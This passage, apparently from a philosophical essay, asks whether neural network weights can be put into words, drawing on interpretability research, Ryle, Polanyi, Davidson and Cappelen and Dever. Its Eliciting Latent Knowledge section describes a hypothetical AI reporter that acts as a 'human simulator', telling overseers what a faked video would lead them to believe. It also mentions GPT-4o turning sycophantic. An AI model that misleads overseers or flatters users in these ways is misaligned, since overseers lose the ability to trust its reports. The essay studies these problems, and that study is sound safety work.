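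This refutes the strict claim that every feature is one direction. Engels and colleagues note that the circle lies in a flat plane, so the finding is consistent with a looser claim that a feature can occupy a few directions at once. It barely weakens the view that words are enough, since the feature can still be named in words, as "day of the week, arranged in a circle".

A continuous circle would be harder to describe in words, because it has infinitely many points and only seven of them have weekday names. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, which they saw as a sign of continuity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the observation but reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring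 days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts to the clock times.

They then moved the activation halfway to the next day and had the model complete sentences about when a train leaves. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a separate direction for early and late changed it by between one and two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day in that separate direction, which has an ordinary name. Doubt between two days moved the activation from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, so it did not fill the gaps between days either.

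These results support the defenders, because seven names and a measure of confidence cover most of what Gupta and colleagues found on the circle. But there are only seven weekdays, and the researchers left continuous properties such as colour for later work. If a colour circle turned out to be continuous, a description could give the hue as an angle, much as Chalmers suggests for redness. The description would then contain numbers as well as words, which most defenders would accept.

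The circle also shows that a description can name a representation correctly and still get the mechanism wrong. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange days or months in a circle without using the circle to do the calculation. Moving the activation shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but they may not compute the answer by going around it.

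### Names that fit only the strongest examples

Suppose a researcher names a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because the twenty texts on which it is most active are all about that bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate this feature too. A reader who has only the name would wrongly expect no activity for a text about the Brooklyn Bridge. Another feature in the same study is named "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters someone. Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name whether the feature will be active when the model summarises an essay about flatterers.

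Defenders reply that a poor name can be improved. Researchers can test names on weak and borderline examples, and replace "Golden Gate Bridge" with "the Golden Gate Bridge, and to a lesser extent other bridges". If no familiar phrase fits, they can coin a word and supply examples across the whole range of activity. Everyday words also have unclear boundaries, and people still use them to make good predictions.

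The corrections make the description longer. Reading out 34 million feature names at one per second would take 13 months without a break, and reading out ten-second descriptions would take almost 11 years. Defenders can answer that nobody has to read them all, because only about 100 features are active at a time. Reading the descriptions of those features would take about 17 minutes, which is reasonable for someone investigating a single mistake. But a hospital that wants to know how the network will behave with future patients cannot tell in advance which descriptions it will need.

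## The view that trained weights are too irregular to summarise

People who think trained weights are too irregular to summarise expect that feature names will always need more correction, because a network that does a complicated job stores a vast number of details that don't follow from any general rule. They accept that words could state any one of these details, but they claim that a text short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much to explain what the network can do.

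Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network has a compact description, which they think understanding has so far always required. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on a deep learning course come to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them all, they know of nobody who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

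### Games with short rules and games without

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. If a network played by those rules, three sentences would describe its function completely, however many weights it had.

Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at about 10^1600, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. A fact that ruled out half of them would be almost useless, since it would take more than 5,300 such facts to narrow the games down to one. They also describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better, so the first ten rules in a Go manual help a beginner but aren't enough to make a strong player.

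The number of possible games is weak evidence by itself. In Nim, players take counters from heaps of any size, but a short calculation gives a winning move whenever one exists. Better evidence is that people have long tried to explain in books how to play Go well, and have mostly failed.

Attempts to shrink trained networks also support this view. In distillation, researchers train a small network to imitate a large one. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They add that people cannot make sense of the smaller networks either, so shrinking a network does not by itself make it readable.

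Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are hard to compress because the world they learn about is. An adult knows that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, by one estimate, and may know megabytes about each. Even one megabyte each would be 30 gigabytes, about as much text as 30,000 long novels. Some tasks involve a much simpler part of the world, and scientists have good compact models of those. One example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady while the head turns.

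### The training recipe as a description

Every trained network can also be described completely by how it was trained. Anyone with the code, the data and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, can repeat the training. If the computer also does its additions in the same order, the resulting weights will be identical to the last bit. A reader with enough computing power could therefore recover every weight from this description, but it does not describe what the network has learned.

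The frost alarm can have a recipe too. The recipe starts with w = −1 and b = 0 and goes through five readings in order: 2 degrees with frost, 5 without, 1 with, 2 with, and 4 without. It adds 1 to b each time the alarm stays silent despite frost, and subtracts 1 each time the alarm fires without frost. The first reading gives a total of −2, so the alarm is wrongly silent and b becomes 1. The third reading raises b to 2 and the fourth raises it to 3. The alarm gets the second and fifth readings right, so they leave b unchanged. The result is (−1, 3), an alarm that fires below 3 degrees.

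The threshold is 3 degrees, but none of the readings in the recipe is 3 degrees, so a reader has to calculate it. Without the first reading, the threshold would be 2 degrees. In a large network, each example slightly changes millions of weights, by amounts that depend on all the earlier examples, so a reader cannot match a line of the data to a part of the network.

The size of the data makes this worse. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. If developers train it on 15 trillion word fragments of about four characters each, the text takes up 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much. The full recipe is therefore far longer than the transcript, and a person would need more than 80,000 years to read it. It looks short in research papers only because they refer to the data instead of printing it. The weights can store only a small part of the text (researchers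 have measured how much, in bits per weight), and the recipe does not show which part the network kept.

But the size of the data cannot be the whole explanation. Some Go programs learn entirely by playing against themselves, so a few pages containing the rules of Go, some code and a seed are enough to regenerate all their weights. Information theorists measure the complexity of a file by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and by that measure these weights are highly compressible. They are no easier to understand, because a reader would still have to play out millions of games to get from those pages to the weights. The third view therefore has to use "incompressible" in a narrower sense, to mean that no short text would let a person work out what the network will do without repeating the training or running the network. The complexity of the world may explain why this is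 true of image classifiers, but it doesn't explain why it is true of Go programs.

Lillicrap and Kording value the training recipe because it shows people how to change a system. They suggest that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. A hospital could learn from the recipe that the training data included no children, and so be wary of using the network on them, but it could not learn what the network would do with a child's scan.

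They do not rule out a better kind of description. They suggest that one sign of success would be a language in which people could write a capable network without training it. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout player shows that something like this is possible for a very small game.

### Exact numbers and approximate concepts

Cognitive scientists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when some began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a concept people have a word for corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. On this view, exact laws hold only for the units and weights, and a description in terms of concepts has to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky compares such a description to Newton's mechanics, which predicts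 the path of a ball very well but only approximates the laws of quantum mechanics.

His example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. The network doesn't contain this rule. It has many units that each stand for a permitted combination of changes, such as current and voltage both going up. The units adjust to one another hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer. With a well-posed question and unlimited time, the answer always follows Ohm's law. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many of the constraints as it can, and its answer may violate the law. "It applies Ohm's law" is therefore a good description within limits, but relying on it outside them would lead to mistakes. However,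 the researchers built this knowledge into the network by hand, so the example does not show how irregular trained weights are.

Smolensky's account of how weights work together is more relevant to training. A positive weight between two units amounts to "if the first is active, the second should be too", but other weights can override it. Translating the weights one at a time would therefore give a long list of sentences, none with a definite consequence by itself. Smolensky discusses a network model of children who correctly say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". The early connections are good enough while the child knows few verbs, most of them irregular. Once the child has learned many regular verbs, the pull towards "-ed" is too strong, and the network needs new connections to cancel it. The sentence "the past tense of 'go' is 'went'" is correct at the beginning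 and at the end, but different weights make it true each time.

He also explains why physics offers little help. Physicists can summarise a gas because they can treat its particles as alike. Predicting a network is more like predicting where 20 out of 10,000 particles will go when every particle has a different mass and there are 500,000 different forces. Physicists avoid such questions or use a computer to answer them.

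Fodor and Pylyshyn made the opposing case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also in 1988. They point out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other. The obvious explanation is that people build both thoughts from the same parts according to rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind works with structured symbols. A neural network may still be the hardware that processes these symbols. At the electrical level, an ordinary computer is also a network of elements that pass signals to one another and switch at thresholds, but its program is made of symbols and instructions.

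If a trained network is like that computer, its weights can look irregular even though a short program describes exactly what they do. The small Breakout network is an example, though Astra planned its weights rather than training them. Systematic behaviour in a trained network does not establish that such a program exists. The circuit network usually behaves as if it contained Ohm's law, and behaves differently only when given conflicting information. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) challenges Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network can do no more than associate unstructured items or implement a symbol system.

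Fodor and Pylyshyn have a stronger reply about vocabulary. They note that linguists and psychologists have long analysed speech and vision into features finer than everyday concepts. One of Smolensky's examples of a feature below the level of concepts is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which refers to how speakers form sounds. Few people would use the phrase, but a phonetician understands it. So a network without units for everyday concepts can still have units that specialists can describe.

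### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the recent version of the third view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by the website AI Frontiers, where they criticise the attempt to explain networks through their units and circuits. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a reduction of more than a billion to one. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model.

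Their second argument is that a summary keeps the main patterns and loses the rare cases, but much of a model's complexity exists to deal with cases that no simple rule covers. Accidents also tend to happen in rare cases, so a hospital that knew only a network's general rules would be poorly prepared for the unusual patients it most needed to be warned about.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that years of research have produced almost no lasting results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the classifier's layers with random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task, but these parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse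 autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

These failures are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but they do not show that no method can work. The argument from size also assumes that an explanation has to be complete enough to replace the model. A doctor can explain a fever by an infection without describing everything else in the patient's body. An explanation can also be much longer than a paragraph, as explanations of the heart are in cardiology textbooks.

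Hendrycks and Hiscott want to describe networks at a higher level. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many units that correspond to a property such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This method also describes activations in words, so their objection to mechanistic interpretability is more about how detailed the description should be than about whether words can describe networks.

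*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers similar criticisms without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts observes that biologists are not discouraged by having to study systems that nobody designed, whereas people designed neural networks and can examine them completely. Complete access doesn't remove the difficulty that Lillicrap and Kording describe, because they already assume it. Potts has a better answer to the charge that the research has produced nothing. As early as 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for analysing image classifiers to find a better classifier.

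Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of weights or activations played no part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term.

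### Understanding without a complete summary

People can understand some things that nobody can compress as a whole. The third view therefore needs more than the claim that nobody can compress a network as a whole to show that nobody can understand it. No rule generates the numbers in a telephone directory from the names, so the directory has no useful summary, yet anyone can read it and find a number in seconds. Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons may have no common principle, but each fits in a short sentence.

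Scientists also explain things without compressing them completely. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, recommends asking how much a model explains about a particular phenomenon. For instance, biologists explain how a nerve cell fires using several incomplete models: one for the structure of the channels in its membrane, another for the voltage across the membrane, and others for the chemistry that alters the channels. Colaço and colleagues add that what counts as intelligible depends on a scientist's training and changes over time. Even *The limited upside of interpretability*, which doubts that studying a model's internal details will beat running it, allows that coarse models might make reliable predictions of limited scope.

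The online post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* suggests that brevity is not enough for a description, since a ZIP file of a network's weights is shorter than the original file but does not explain the network. A commenter suspects that most of the reduction comes from the inefficient format in which computers store the weights, and proposes compressing random numbers in the same format. If the random numbers shrank as much, the reduction would have nothing to do with what the network had learned.

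The post suggests that a good description should be locally decodable, meaning that a reader should be able to answer a question about one part of the network from a small part of the text, as with the telephone directory. The term comes from coding theory, where a locally decodable code lets a reader recover any bit of a message from a few bits of the encoded version, even if some of that version is damaged. If the reader may look at only two bits, the length of the encoded version has to grow exponentially with the length of the message.

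This drawback does not apply to descriptions of networks, because it comes from protecting the message against damage. With an undamaged copy of the original, a reader can look up any bit directly. Another commenter asks why the parts of an explanation should match the parts of the file. The four weights 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588, arranged in a square table, rotate any point by 54 degrees (the thread gives the angle as 36). "Rotate by 54 degrees" describes the whole table and is a better answer than any single weight.

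Suppose a hospital wants to know how a network behaves on blurred scans, and the description of its weights runs to thousands of pages, two of them about blur. Those two pages are enough only if nothing in the others would change the answer. Irregularity matters most here, because one weight can override another and a rare combination of features can reverse the usual result. Developers may be able to reduce the problem by training models to be easier to describe. For an existing network, the hospital can test the two pages against the network's decisions on blurred scans, including unusual ones.

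Part of a description is not always enough to answer a question about the network. For example, the hospital may also want to know whether the network would ever recommend a fatal dose. Two pages can reveal a case in which it would, but they cannot rule out such a case on another page.

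## The view that some learned knowledge cannot be put in human terms

On the fourth view, some of what a network has learned cannot be expressed in human terms at any length. People who think trained weights are too irregular to summarise, by contrast, accept that a sentence could state any one detail. Some who hold the fourth view argue that part of what a network learns is skill or perception, and that people cannot fully put even their own skills and perceptions into words. Others argue that a network may classify things using concepts that people do not have.

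### Knowing how to do something

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as swim or play chess, from knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the idea that skilled people act well because they first consult facts they know. His objection goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering some relevant fact.
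2. Considering a fact is also something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may recall a sound maxim that has nothing to do with the position in front of her.
3. To consider the fact intelligently, she would have to consider a further fact first, and so on without end.
4. Nobody could then begin to do anything intelligently, which is absurd.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several replies to the regress argument. Carl Ginet observed that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without first thinking that this will open it. The person uses knowledge of a fact without first considering it, so the regress never starts. Defenders of Ryle answer that applying the right fact can be intelligent even when it isn't deliberate, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. *Problems with Intellectualism*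 also argues that automatic mechanisms cannot end the regress in an account of skilful action.

Ryle gave another version, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that applies more directly to descriptions. Suppose a student accepts that the frost alarm fires below 3 degrees and that it is now 1 degree, but does not see that the alarm will fire. The teacher adds that if the alarm fires below 3 degrees and it is 1 degree, the alarm will fire. The student accepts this too but still cannot draw the conclusion, and more sentences of the same kind would not help. Every description therefore relies on an ability that its reader must already have. This is also true of cookery books, so it does not show that weights contain anything special that words leave out.

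The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand, but they cannot say how. Polanyi granted that a witness can convey much of what he knows about a face to the police by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths, though the witness still cannot say how he matches the pictures to the face he remembers.

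In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. To stay upright at a given angle of lean, a rider steers along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Learning this rule does not help a beginner stay on a bicycle, so a text can describe a skill correctly without teaching it. An engineer might use the rule to build a machine that balances, so a round-trip test could show little loss with the engineer as the reader, but it would show that nearly the whole skill was missing if the reader were a beginner.

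Ludwig Wittgenstein, in section 78 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), compared knowing the height of Mont Blanc, knowing how people use the word "game", and knowing how a clarinet sounds. Someone who is surprised that a person can know something and be unable to say it is probably thinking of cases like the mountain. Acousticians can describe much about a clarinet's sound. Odd multiples of the base frequency dominate its low notes, and a full list of frequencies and their strengths would let a synthesiser imitate the instrument. But someone who had never heard a clarinet could study the list and still fail to recognise one on the radio. Similarly, a description of a network that tells clarinets from oboes could name every frequency that matters and still leave its reader unable to tell them apart by ear.

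### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). They pointed out that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "Hannah knows where to buy milk", which clearly reports knowledge of a fact. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives a simplified version of their theory, in which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

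The theory needs the last clause to handle cases like this one. A swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes this, and it is true, but he would still drown if someone threw him in. Stanley and Williamson can reply that he knows the fact only by observation, not yet in a practical way. Critics find the notion of knowing a fact in a practical way obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that a person would also have to take up the fact properly, under the correct mode, which restarts Ryle's regress.

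Stanley later tried to answer the swimming example without practical modes. He suggested that a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state, which the learner does not know. The Encyclopedia describes a counterexample in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how to swim, though her body has not changed. She learns how she can swim in her present state by watching a recording of herself from the day before, but like the learner, she would still drown.

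Even if know-how is knowledge of facts, a text may not be able to pass it on. The sentence "This is a way to ride" may state exactly what Hannah knows, but someone who reads it without seeing the demonstration is worse off than the learner at the pool.

Carlotta Pavese answers the charge of obscurity by comparing a practical way of representing a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest steps that a particular system can carry out. Given the architecture, a weights file does this for a computer by reducing the task to simple arithmetic, which people can also do. The Breakout network that Astra wrote has 815 nonzero numbers, so someone with a pencil who spent ten seconds on each would need about two and a quarter hours to choose a move, and he would always choose the same move as the network. If being able to carry out all the steps is enough for know-how, he knows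 how to play the game, but many people would deny this because he could not play without the sheet of numbers.

### Shades that have no names

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people perceive finer differences than they have concepts for. English has eleven basic colour words and a paint catalogue may have a few thousand names, but estimates of how many colours people can tell apart run into the millions. Evans doubted that anyone has a separate concept for each of these shades. Philosophers say such an experience has non-conceptual content, because a person can have the experience without the concepts needed to specify what it represents.

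John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a sample can think of its exact colour as "that shade". He held that this phrase expresses a concept as long as the person can still recognise the shade, at least briefly, after the sample has gone. Sean Kelly objected in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) that people often cannot do this. They can see that two neighbouring samples on a paint card differ, but a minute later be unable to tell which of the two they are looking at.

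Fine distinctions are less of a problem for descriptions of networks, because these can contain numerals. A screen that mixes 256 levels each of red, green and blue can show about 16.8 million colours, and each has a six-character code. Activations, like weights, can take only finitely many values, so numerals can express every distinction a network makes. But readers learn little from a code unless they can see the colour it stands for.

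A description could also include samples. "Responds to this texture", printed beside a picture, can be as exact as "that shade" beside a paint card. But it works only if the reader notices in the picture what the network responds to. The paint card works because people have similar eyes, whereas a network may respond to a faint regularity among the pixels that no person can see.

### Tacit knowledge in trained networks

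The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati applied Polanyi's phrase to neural networks in *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM. Early AI researchers had more success with tasks that people can explain, such as chess, than with recognising faces, which networks later learned to do from labelled examples. Kambhampati complains that researchers now use examples even where people could state what they know. One group trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although simple rules govern the puzzle. Companies convert their written procedures into data so that a network can learn the procedures from it.

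His examples show that a network can learn something without using words even when words for it exist. Someone who inspects the weights of a network that solves the cube may find nothing readable, but published manuals explain how to solve it. So the fact that a network learned something from examples doesn't show that it can't be put into words.

Kambhampati still expects such networks to be hard to interpret, because the representations a network forms from raw data may have little in common with those of the doctor who uses it. He cites a commercially approved melanoma detector that made errors when harmless moles had surgical markings on the skin next to them. Part of his complaint is now out of date, since people can give language models rules in plain English. But being able to follow those rules doesn't necessarily make a model easy to describe.

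Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising AI, claimed that computers could never drive cars. Lowney (2026) writes in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus thought driving relies on human skills that nobody could spell out as the explicit instructions computers require. Driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities. Their developers relied heavily on training networks from examples, so Dreyfus may have been right that nobody could write out the skill but wrong that a computer would need written instructions.

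Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, calls the recent progress of AI a strong validation of Polanyi's account of knowledge. But Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge separates people from machines, because machines run on explicit principles. A trained network does explicit arithmetic at every step and still recognises faces. Either this counts as tacit knowledge and Polanyi was wrong to think that such knowledge separates people from machines, or it doesn't and the success of networks is weak evidence about how people know things.

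Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that there is no rule by which a network calls one picture a cat and another a dog, so researchers looking for one can hope only for partial interpretations. The argument draws on Wittgenstein. A rule needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it, the interpretation is a further rule, and so on. People therefore learn what a word means from how others use it, much as networks learn "cat" and "dog" from examples.

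One of Demichelis's own examples counts against so strong a conclusion. An image classifier learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, because the wolves in its training photographs all stood in snow. This description of what it learned is a partial interpretation, but anyone can use it to predict which photographs the classifier will get wrong. The regress of interpretations also applies to "fires below 3 degrees", yet most readers could build a working alarm from that description. Demichelis is right that every description depends on the reader's judgement, but people use such descriptions successfully in other subjects.

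### Concepts that people do not have

Even if a network has learned a fact rather than a skill, people might be unable to state it if they lack the concepts. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether humans and AI systems can share concepts at all. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. On one version, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him, whatever today's speakers believe about him.

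A network that rates borrowers may have no intentions, but its output "Lucie is high risk" could likewise get a meaning from the network's history and from the people who use it. Cappelen and Dever insist that this needs an argument, because the English words in the output might stand for contents particular to the network, or for nothing.

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers what would happen if an AI system represented contents unlike ours. In one example, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody can work out why. A data-mining system searches hospital records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. The system lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor could be an undetected disease, in which case doctors need only name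 it. But it could also cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category people have, and then people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

People would at least know that the factor is a category, and they might learn it from instances. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps and keeps revising its method of drawing them. Its maps might come to mix spatial, temporal and political relations, using symbols that have no meaning individually. People might then be unable to recognise them as maps.

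Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about communicating with such systems. Sometimes a human concept is close enough to the foreign one, or covers part of it, much as a verbal description of a painting conveys some of what the painting depicts. Even a different type of content may be close enough. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but a listener who takes it as the statement "I am in pain" will still understand most of what matters.

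People could also adopt the foreign concept by coining a word for it, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend. Cappelen and Dever point out that anyone could start using "gloobish" today to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but they would learn nothing about the feature. People want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. It is much less clear how a human word could acquire that meaning from a machine, since deferring to experts involves respecting them and crediting them with knowledge.

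These invented examples show only that such concepts are possible. Researchers have looked for real ones in the chess program AlphaZero and in medical images.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if every human concept has a counterpart inside a network, people may not be able to find it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. *ARC's first technical report*, the center's announcement of the study, describes the core difficulty as how to learn a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

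In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a video of the room and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose actions whose results look good to them. Many of the actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video would look fine. But if the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because of the screen, its internal calculations must reflect the screen somehow.

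Christiano and colleagues would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They consider adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Training could produce a direct translator, which finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

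| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the video shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and a faked video shows it in place | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the video is misleading. People cannot correct the human simulator in those cases, because the video misleads them too.

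In a simple case, the translation itself is easy to state. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond, then reports which of the person's three options matches its location. The predictor's knowledge of where the diamond is can therefore be put in human terms.

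Finding the translation would be harder if the predictor calculated in terms of atoms, or forecast social trends from principles that never mention individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the network's calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

They propose many ways of making training favour the direct translator, and look for a case in which each would fail. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may get longer as the predictor becomes larger and more detailed, while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so the simulator could eventually be simpler than the translator.

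Another proposal is for AI assistants to teach people what the predictor has learned, so that people can judge harder cases. This could take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They also consider searching directly for the model of the world with which people would make the best predictions, but that model might have no component that corresponds to "diamond".

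Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if a single conceivable case defeats it, and they mostly assume that the predictor reasons with a tidy diagram of variables and probabilities. Their counterexamples show that a fluent answer in plain English may describe what a person would think rather than what the network represents, even if every answer people could check were correct. The counterexamples do not show how often real training produces such a human simulator.

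### Davidson's argument and systems that do not speak

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is the best-known argument against concepts that are wholly foreign to us. Davidson associates a system of concepts with a language, so a wholly different system would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. He then argues as follows:

1. To treat some activity as speech, an interpreter has to work out both what the speakers mean and what they believe.
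2. Neither is possible without the other, so the interpreter has to begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards.
3. If this succeeds, the interpreter has translated much of the language, and the speakers' concepts are not wholly different from ours.
4. If it fails completely, there is no good reason to think that the activity was speech.

Davidson argues that we do not understand what truth in a language is independently of translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to use an English sentence such as "snow is white". This is his reply to the possible objection that foreign sentences could be true even though nobody can translate them.

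Davidson does allow for smaller differences. One language may have a word that no phrase in another language matches, and people can discover this because the two languages have so much else in common. But he thinks there is often no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat whose rear mast stands further back. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat. Similarly, we could say that the classifier that labels snow as "wolf" has a false belief about wolves, or that it has a concept that covers both wolves and snow. Either description would predict the same labels.

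The unknown factor behind the early deaths is therefore compatible with Davidson's argument, because people understand nearly everything else about the case. The unrecognisable maps are incompatible with it, because by his standard nobody would have grounds for calling them maps.

Cappelen and Dever reply to followers of Davidson that an interpreter might see that a system classifies objects by some standard and still have no category that matches it. They add that Davidson's method requires a subject with beliefs and desires, while the AI systems they have in mind have nothing like desires and have states that only resemble beliefs.

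I find that the answer about beliefs matters most for weights.

 

Davidson's argument does not show that every feature in a network has a human name, because it is about what we can treat as speech, and an image classifier is not a speaker. The classifier's activations can still divide images into groups that no human word describes. Researchers can establish such a division without translating it, by checking whether it holds for new images, whether it recurs in other networks trained on the same task, and whether altering the activations changes the output, as in the Othello experiment.

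It does make it harder to claim that such a feature is a concept, or that the network knows something through it. Cappelen and Dever discuss someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and that the position of its quartz crystals gives it this meaning. He would need to explain why the crystals mean anything. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what meanings are for, and compare this with recessions. People who trade by barter have no interest rates, but a slump in bartering could still be a recession for them, whereas a widespread need for haircuts could not. Similarly, the category behind the early deaths has a recognisable use if it helps predict who will die, and people can check those predictions by counting deaths, without understanding the category.

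Language models are closer to the speakers Davidson had in mind, because people can understand most of the models' sentences and check many of them. This is some reason to expect the models' concepts to overlap with ours, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a foreign speaker. Training pushes the models to write what a person would have written, and a human simulator would also produce sentences that people understand.

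### What a new word can supply

A new word might make up for a missing concept. Suppose someone names the category behind the early deaths and shows doctors a few hundred cases, and the doctors eventually learn to identify new cases without the system. They can then state what the network learned in a sentence.

A missing skill is different, because learning its name does not supply it. A beginner who learns the word "backhand" plays tennis no better. Ryle observed that people can learn a fact suddenly but acquire a skill gradually, and that they can know in part how to do something. Practice may therefore teach a skill that a definition cannot. Even with practice, people may be unable to learn some of a network's skills, because those skills require more speed or memory than any person has. People could still describe what such a skill achieves and when it fails, and a computer could acquire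 it by copying the file of weights.

Some concepts also depend on a skill. Someone who has never heard a clarinet can learn the definition of the word, but has to listen to the instrument to recognise its sound. If a hospital is given a new word for a pattern that a network finds in scans, it should test whether its radiologists can learn to find the pattern themselves. If they cannot, they will understand the word only as "whatever the network is detecting".

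## How much information the weights hold and how long a description must be

How long a description of a network must be depends partly on how much information its weights hold. File size is a poor measure of that information, because a 16-bit weight takes up 16 bits of storage whether or not training has put anything useful in it.

### Length relative to a reader

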